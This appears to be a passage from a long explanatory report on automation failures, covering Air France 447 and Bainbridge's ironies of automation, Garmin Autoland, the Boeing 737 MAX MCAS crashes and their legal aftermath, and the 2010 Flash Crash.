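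Regulators classed the loss of all airspeed readings as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft, recognise the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

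The near misses had been recorded, but because those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, Airbus, Air France and the authorities wrongly concluded that the procedure kept the risk under control. They concentrated on the probes instead. EASA had decided not to require airlines to change the probes, but Air France was replacing them anyway, and its first aircraft had received the new model on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

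The BEA made 41 recommendations. It called for pilots to get regular practice in recovering from a stall by hand at high altitude, and for studies of high clouds so that regulators could set more realistic tests for equipment such as probes. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which the crew of flight 447 did not have.

### Bainbridge's argument

Twenty-six years earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained why a handover like this is so difficult. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

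Her argument starts with the designer, who automates every task that can be specified and leaves the operator with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But reliable automation removes the easy work that would have kept the operator in practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom need. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual when taking over.

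Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Monitoring an automated system doesn't provide the same feel, because even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if it fails. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

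Flight 447 fits most of this. The failure was rare and sudden, and the copilots had to diagnose it while flying in an unfamiliar way. The accident is weaker evidence that they had lost a skill, because neither had ever trained to hand-fly at high altitude, so they may never have learned how. They had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic.

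### What pilots retain and what they forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while a second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying had held up reasonably well, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During arrivals they kept to the assigned course almost every time, however much automation they used. They controlled speed less reliably during abandoned landings, with errors of more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases under one of the two manual set-ups.

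The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them.

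| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who diagnosed it | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The airspeed test resembles flight 447, but unlike that flight's crew, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. Only five added thrust, however, and half the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

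About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). That fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study had only 16 pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The pilots whose minds wandered more may have been worse at diagnosis all along. A 1971 experiment cited by Casner and colleagues provides better evidence of forgetting. It retested pilots after four months without flying and found that they had kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

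The 2014 results may also overstate the skills of future pilots. All 16 pilots in the study had learned to fly by hand before they depended on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if training emphasizes those basics less. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants whose operators still relied on skills from the manual era.

### Mode confusion

Pilots can also get into trouble while the automation is still on. An autopilot has several modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. In mode confusion, the crew believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another. The Air Current, an aviation news service, cites Air Inter flight 148, an A320 that crashed in 1992, killing 87 people, probably after a pilot entered a command in the wrong mode. Two years later, an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, after the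 crew's control inputs had opposed the autopilot's. The FAA report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), an early official study of the problem, opens with the Nagoya crash.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, updated that study. It found that mode confusion was still occurring, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. It also found weaknesses in how pilots recovered from stalls and handled the aircraft after an automated system handed back control.

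It is harder to say how often this happens. According to Wings' *Is automation eroding pilots' skills*, the group studied 26 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which automation played a role. A news story about a draft, *Reliance on autopilot is now the biggest threat to flight safety* (2013), said that about two thirds of the pilots in the accident reports had struggled with manual flying or made errors with the onboard computers. Even if that figure is right, it combines two different problems and covers only flights that went wrong, so it does not give an error rate per flight and cannot support the story's headline.

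### Does automation prevent more errors than it causes?

The main reply to Bainbridge is that flying became much safer as automation spread. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group accepts this and credits automated systems with a significant part of the improvement. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general cites an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. If automation had no effect on risk, about 90% of accidents would therefore happen with it switched on.

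Nobody can compare pilots and autopilots simply by counting their errors. Investigators write up the flights on which a handover failed, but an autopilot that corrects a drift, or a pilot who rescues a flight from faulty automation, leaves no accident to investigate. The working group found that pilots often reduce risks in this way and that very few data sources record it. The comparison of aircraft generations is better evidence, and it favors automation, especially flight envelope protection.

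The reply therefore seems right about the total, but it does not refute Bainbridge's argument, because automation can prevent most accidents and still leave pilots badly prepared for the rest. The working group wanted airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, but Casner and colleagues' results suggest that navigation and fault-finding need practice more urgently. Repeating known scenarios may not help much. The BEA made the same criticism of simulator sessions, in which pilots more or less know what is about to fail and so are never surprised.

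### The Garmin Autoland landing of 2025

Garmin's Emergency Autoland does the opposite, taking control from a pilot who can no longer fly. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that more than 1,700 aircraft are equipped with it.

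Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland engaged automatically. It landed safely near Denver 36 minutes after take-off, based on the times in heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were awake, although the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and early news reports said that a pilot had lost consciousness. The operator told King Air Magazine that the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the system.

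One success is very little evidence of reliability, since even a system that fails 95% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's test flights provide more evidence, but the safety case assumed that the pilots could not fly. According to The Air Current, this let Garmin meet a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems, because an aircraft with nobody able to fly it would probably crash without the system.

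That tradeoff changes when the pilots are conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed in one landing in 1,000. It would make passengers much safer if their only pilot had collapsed, but it would increase the risk tenfold for a crew who would crash only once in 10,000 such landings. The King Air's crew faced much worse conditions than usual, so their choice may well have been sensible, but nobody had measured the system against pilots who could still fly.

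Garmin also had not designed Autoland for pilots who wanted to supervise it. A pilot flying nearby recorded a crew member saying that the crew could talk only on the emergency frequency. The flight manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would need to know.

Some autonomy researchers prefer systems with no human involvement, because this removes the chance of a misunderstanding between pilot and machine. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer for that reason. Autoland automates the whole landing, but the King Air's pilots remained legally responsible for the flight and could cancel the system at any time. If they had needed to cancel it, they would have had to take control suddenly, close to the ground. Garmin is now reconsidering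 some of its assumptions, and the FAA is investigating.

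## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight control function that relied on one sensor

Boeing had not told the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 that their 737 MAX had a function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down while they flew by hand. MCAS did so repeatedly after the flight took off from Jakarta in October 2018, and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

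Much of the evidence about how Boeing developed MCAS comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report's harsher judgements are therefore those of one party, but they are based largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low, and its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on the 757. To make the new engines fit, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

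This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. If the pilots added thrust with the nose already high, the nose tended to rise further, towards a stall. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires in certification tests, test pilots also felt the resistance slacken as they pulled back on the control column, whereas the rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

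### How MCAS worked

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust its angle, or trim it, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The committee's report and the messages Boeing sent to airlines after the first crash describe the sequence:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a flight control computer read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors on the aircraft's nose.
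2. If the reading was too high, the computer moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped and the pilot could trim the nose back up.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

MCAS was meant to lower the nose until the sensor's reading fell, then stop. If the sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS could activate repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic trim on earlier 737s, but Boeing had to bypass that safeguard because it had designed MCAS to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, but they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

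### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX with a refurbished one. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and on the next flight MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

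The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought it and dealt with other confusing warnings. After 13 minutes the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*) and blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019).

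On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about the stabilizer without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. The House committee counts four MCAS activations in the next six minutes. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches after the second activation. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, which made the trim wheel hard to turn, and the first officer told the captain that manual trim was not working. The crew apparently restored the electric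 trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### Where the hazard analysis failed

The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. This rating largely determined what the design needed. If an angle-of-attack sensor failed once in 100,000 flight hours, for example, a function that relied on it alone would just meet the limit for a major failure but exceed the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on a single sensor, whatever its failure rate, because no single failure may be catastrophic.

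The lower rating depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance assumed they would react to such a fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". One test can't show how often airline pilots would be that slow, but it did show that a delay of a few seconds could make the fault catastrophic. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and acknowledged that the rules did not require it to.

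Boeing's tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it was in service. The NTSB found that the tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On both accident flights, the false angle of attack set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had to deal with several apparent emergencies at once. The analysis, like the certification of the A330's airspeed system, relied on pilots to recognise a problem that the aircraft did not clearly identify.

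In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer further, raising the limit for a single activation at low speed from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing needed the change to meet the requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. But according to the committee, Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse single and multiple failures of the new version. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, had approved the redesign. He told the committee that he didn't know at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

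In 2015 another employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had countered a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague saw no safety issue except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The crews in both accidents ended up in roughly that situation.

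The MAX came standard with a cockpit alert that showed when the two sensors disagreed. A software error had linked the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped the crews or the mechanics identify the bad sensor.

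MCAS was a fixed program, and investigators did not trace either crash to a coding error. It received a high reading and pushed the nose down, as its detailed specification required. The committee nevertheless found that MCAS violated Boeing's own design requirements that it should "not interfere with dive recovery" or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's flying. Those requirements described how the aircraft should behave, but the detailed specification did not achieve that when a sensor was wrong. The errors were in the specification and in the hazard analysis that was supposed to expose its dangers.

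### What Boeing left out of the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

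MCAS threatened that goal. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees warned that emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They proposed keeping the name inside the company but describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. This was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of Speed Trim, but the meeting record shows that the group wanted to avoid extra work and cost.

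On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the function from the flight crew manual. It told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later testified that the company had left MCAS out to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

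That principle is reasonable for most software, since no pilot could learn every rule in a flight control computer. It is much harder to defend for MCAS, because the hazard analysis assumed that pilots would correct MCAS failures.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives examine designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

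At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another had agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. These failures to inform the FAA did not always break its rules, so the arrangement was partly to blame, along with the people in it.

In 2019 the FAA commissioned an outside assessment from a panel that included NASA and civil aviation authorities from around the world. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reached conclusions similar to the committee's, but without the party affiliation. The panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that those it did assign had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). As a result, the FAA could not properly judge Boeing's proposed certification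 work on MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

Boeing replied to the House committee that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators by name as a new system. The panel accepted that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS. But separate groups had received the information in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system might do. The panel believed that if the FAA's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a formal study. That study would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

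Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee saw this as an argument against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice in five months.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report in December 2022. They named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and gave little weight to the crew's performance. The American NTSB and the French BEA, which had both taken part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS played a central role, but each published comments saying the report neglected what the pilots did.

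The stall warning began just after take-off, before MCAS first activated, and the BEA said the crew should have responded with the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed. Instead the captain tried to engage the autopilot. The crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed. The faster it flew, the more force the pilots needed to move the column and the trim wheel. The BEA also thought the pilots had used the electric trim switches too little, since the switches could have undone most of each MCAS movement. The NTSB wanted a fuller analysis of how the two pilots had divided their tasks and worked together.

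The crew had also received some warning. Boeing had sent airlines the cutout procedure and a description of MCAS four months before the crash, and the NTSB objected to the Ethiopian finding that this information was missing. The captain had more than 5,500 flying hours on 737s, but the first officer had only 207, and pilots don't get practice from reading a bulletin or a procedure.

Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, argued that manufacturers should not build in flaws and expect pilots to compensate for them.

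A hazard analysis has to assume ordinary crews, including tired or inexperienced ones, so the crew's errors on flight 302 do not justify rating the fault as "major". Those errors help to explain the second crash, and the American and French agencies may well be right that better flying could have saved the flight. But three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, including the crew of the flight before Lion Air 610, and the only one that survived had a third pilot to help.

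The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical problem from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. If the NTSB is right, a manufacturing fault did not cause the failure, but the single-sensor design looks worse, because birds often hit airliners near the ground.

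### The redesign and the return to service

In its August 2020 review of the aircraft, the FAA listed the function's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing had already announced changes that addressed both.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one at a time | Activates only if both sensors agree |
| Activations | Could repeat while the reading stayed high | Activates once in response to a false reading |
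| Authority | Repeated movements could overpower the column | Pilots can always override it with the column |

With two sensors, the new software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it turns MCAS off when they disagree. This is sensible because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres, and losing it is far less dangerous than having it act on false data. The limit on MCAS's authority provides a second defence in case both sensors are wrong in the same way.

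The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, much longer than many had expected a software fix to take, partly because reviewers found further problems. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, the airline had to install the new software, make sure the sensor-disagreement alert worked and separate some of the wiring to the stabilizer. Pilots also had to complete the simulator training that Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

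### Legal and regulatory consequences

In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for delegating the FAA's certification work to manufacturers. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates work on critical design features. It can still delegate work to manufacturers. The FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX in 2019, and it let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025.

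The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the decision to rely on one sensor. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that postponed prosecution, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026). Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot on the 737, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

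The Justice Department declared in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the deal as contrary to the public interest, according to the families' lawyer, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Prosecutors gave up on a conviction and signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025. It committed Boeing to $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and spending on safety and quality, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The department argued that a trial might end with no further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

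Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case. On 31 March 2026, the court ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights under the law on crime victims, and that it had no power under that law to review the dismissal. In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

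Civil cases against Boeing have continued. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on flight 302, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air have also sued, accusing Boeing of overstating the MAX's safety to win their order. They have asked a judge to make a former Boeing executive testify about what the company's leaders knew while the aircraft was in development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

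## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs reacting to one another

In the Flash Crash, programs at many firms did the damage together, whereas MCAS was a single program that acted on a false reading. Most of the trading programs apparently worked as their owners intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* reports that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Most prices had recovered within about half an hour.

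### Order books and intermediaries

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors trade E-minis to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall in shares they own.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Suppose buyers are offering to buy 100 contracts at 1,100 each and another 200 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 250 contracts gets 1,100 for each of the first 100 and 1,099.75 for each of the other 150, so the price drops. A market is liquid when it has enough waiting orders for people to trade large amounts without moving the price much.

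Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from sellers and resell to buyers a little later. They try to hold few contracts because the price may move against them. Many are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with few open. Intermediaries in the E-mini had no duty to keep buying when prices fell.

### From the sell program to the recovery

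Two regulators investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within 12 days. The final findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, followed on 30 September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the central passage, which gives this sequence:

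| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owns. |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
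| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price. |

The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The regulators did not name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

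Arbitrageurs, traders who profit when the same thing has two prices, spread the selling to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, or funds that held them. Falling share prices then set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. In some shares, the only buy orders left were *stub quotes*, placeholder offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

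The five-second pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange's software stops all trades. During the pause, traders can still add, change or cancel orders, and an auction sets the restart price. The price stopped falling immediately after the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped, although a price that low might have attracted buyers anyway.

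### Why the program sold faster as the market got worse

Tying sales to volume makes sense in a normal market. Heavy trading usually means that many buyers are present, so a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down. But volume also includes trades between intermediaries, who are only passing contracts along. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers:

| Contracts in one minute | Normal trading | Intermediaries trade with one another |
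|---|---|---|
| Trades involving outside investors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trades between intermediaries | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total volume | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Program's sales in the next minute (9%) | 900 | 2,700 |

The program sells three times as fast in the second case, although outside investors want no more contracts than before. The intermediaries who buy the extra contracts want to resell them quickly, so they trade more among themselves, and the volume rises again. A minimum price or a cap on sales per minute would have interrupted this loop.

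High-frequency traders did buy and sell rapidly among themselves as the price fell. The program's speed also fits the example. On the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts traded per minute on average, according to data from Kirilenko and colleagues. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed two hours and 20 minutes to complete its order. Instead it sold 35,000 in about 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, five times as fast. The loop can't account for the whole difference, because worries about European government debt had already made trading unusually heavy that day.

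### What the high-frequency traders did

To find out how intermediaries behaved, Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during main trading hours from 3 to 6 May. The data covered more than 15,000 accounts and identified the account on each side of a trade by a code. The researchers classed an account as an intermediary if it traded regularly on the first three days, ended each day with a position small relative to its trading volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May, even if it stopped acting as an intermediary during the crash.

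The researchers then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. During the crash, this relationship changed for market makers but stayed almost exactly the same for high-frequency traders as on the three days before.

That doesn't clear the high-frequency traders, because they usually bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell. On 3–5 May they accounted for about 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting offer to buy at the best price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a step. They tended to take the last good offers before slower traders could withdraw them. New offers soon replace those in a liquid market, but on 6 May there were hardly any left.

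The intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale either. Their combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that was 8% of what the program was trying to sell. While the price was falling, accounts that were mainly selling that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than the mainly buying accounts bought. Another group bought most of the difference, including arbitrageurs who could hold more E-minis because they were selling shares at the same time. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline, and the price dropped further.

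Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to an economic theory that being ready to buy at all times is expensive, so intermediaries keep less capacity than a rare, very large sale requires. Such a sale can then cause a crash without any bad news. But their study covers only one crash, and prices and holdings affect each other, so they make no claim about cause. They also had no data on orders that traders cancelled.

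The unchanged pattern is the most useful finding for judging the safety of trading software. A firm could have tested its program on the previous three days, found nothing wrong and correctly predicted how the program would behave on the fourth day. But the market around it, including everyone else's programs, had changed.

### Other explanations: broken arbitrage and spoofing

The official account treats the sell program as the trigger. Kirilenko and colleagues' results fit that account but don't independently support it, because the regulators based part of their narrative on an early version of the paper. Nanex, a market data firm, disputed the program's role and argued that it never sold by accepting waiting offers to buy. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available, and half were limit orders,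 which specify a minimum price. So the program was less indiscriminate than the phrase "regardless of price" suggests, but it didn't only wait for buyers.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. Normally, when someone sells heavily in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and sell in other markets, which gives the seller access to buyers everywhere. If arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. Just before the crash, prices for the same shares had diverged across exchanges, and the shares in which this happened first were the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events supports their explanation, but whatever drove away the arbitrageurs could also have driven away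 other buyers.

Five years after the crash, the US government also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a British day trader who worked from his parents' home near Heathrow. He had placed large orders he never intended to fulfil, which is known as spoofing. Large fake sell orders suggest the price is about to fall, and other traders' programs, which read the order book, may respond by selling or withdrawing their own offers to buy. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

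Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he had manipulated the market, but it did not establish that he caused the crash. Records of the full order book make it highly unlikely that his orders caused it, though they may have slightly reduced liquidity that was already low.

The explanations based on the sell program and the failure of arbitrage are easier to reconcile. The program had to find buyers quickly for a very large sale. Intermediaries had little capacity to buy, and the arbitrageurs who took most of the contracts could keep buying only while they could sell shares at prices they trusted. On this reading, the program started the crash, and the links between markets determined how bad it became.

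### Cancelled trades, price bands and circuit breakers

Exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. This spared many small investors, but a cancellation can hurt the other party to the trade, such as someone who bought a share at a very low price and had already resold it. It also requires an arbitrary cut-off. Because the cut-off was 60%, someone who sold at 59% below the earlier price was left with the loss.

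The SEC then tried to prevent such trades. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC later extended this rule to more shares and to 344 funds, and banned stub quotes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. It also began requiring brokers to check orders before they reach the market, a rule that Knight Capital broke in 2012.

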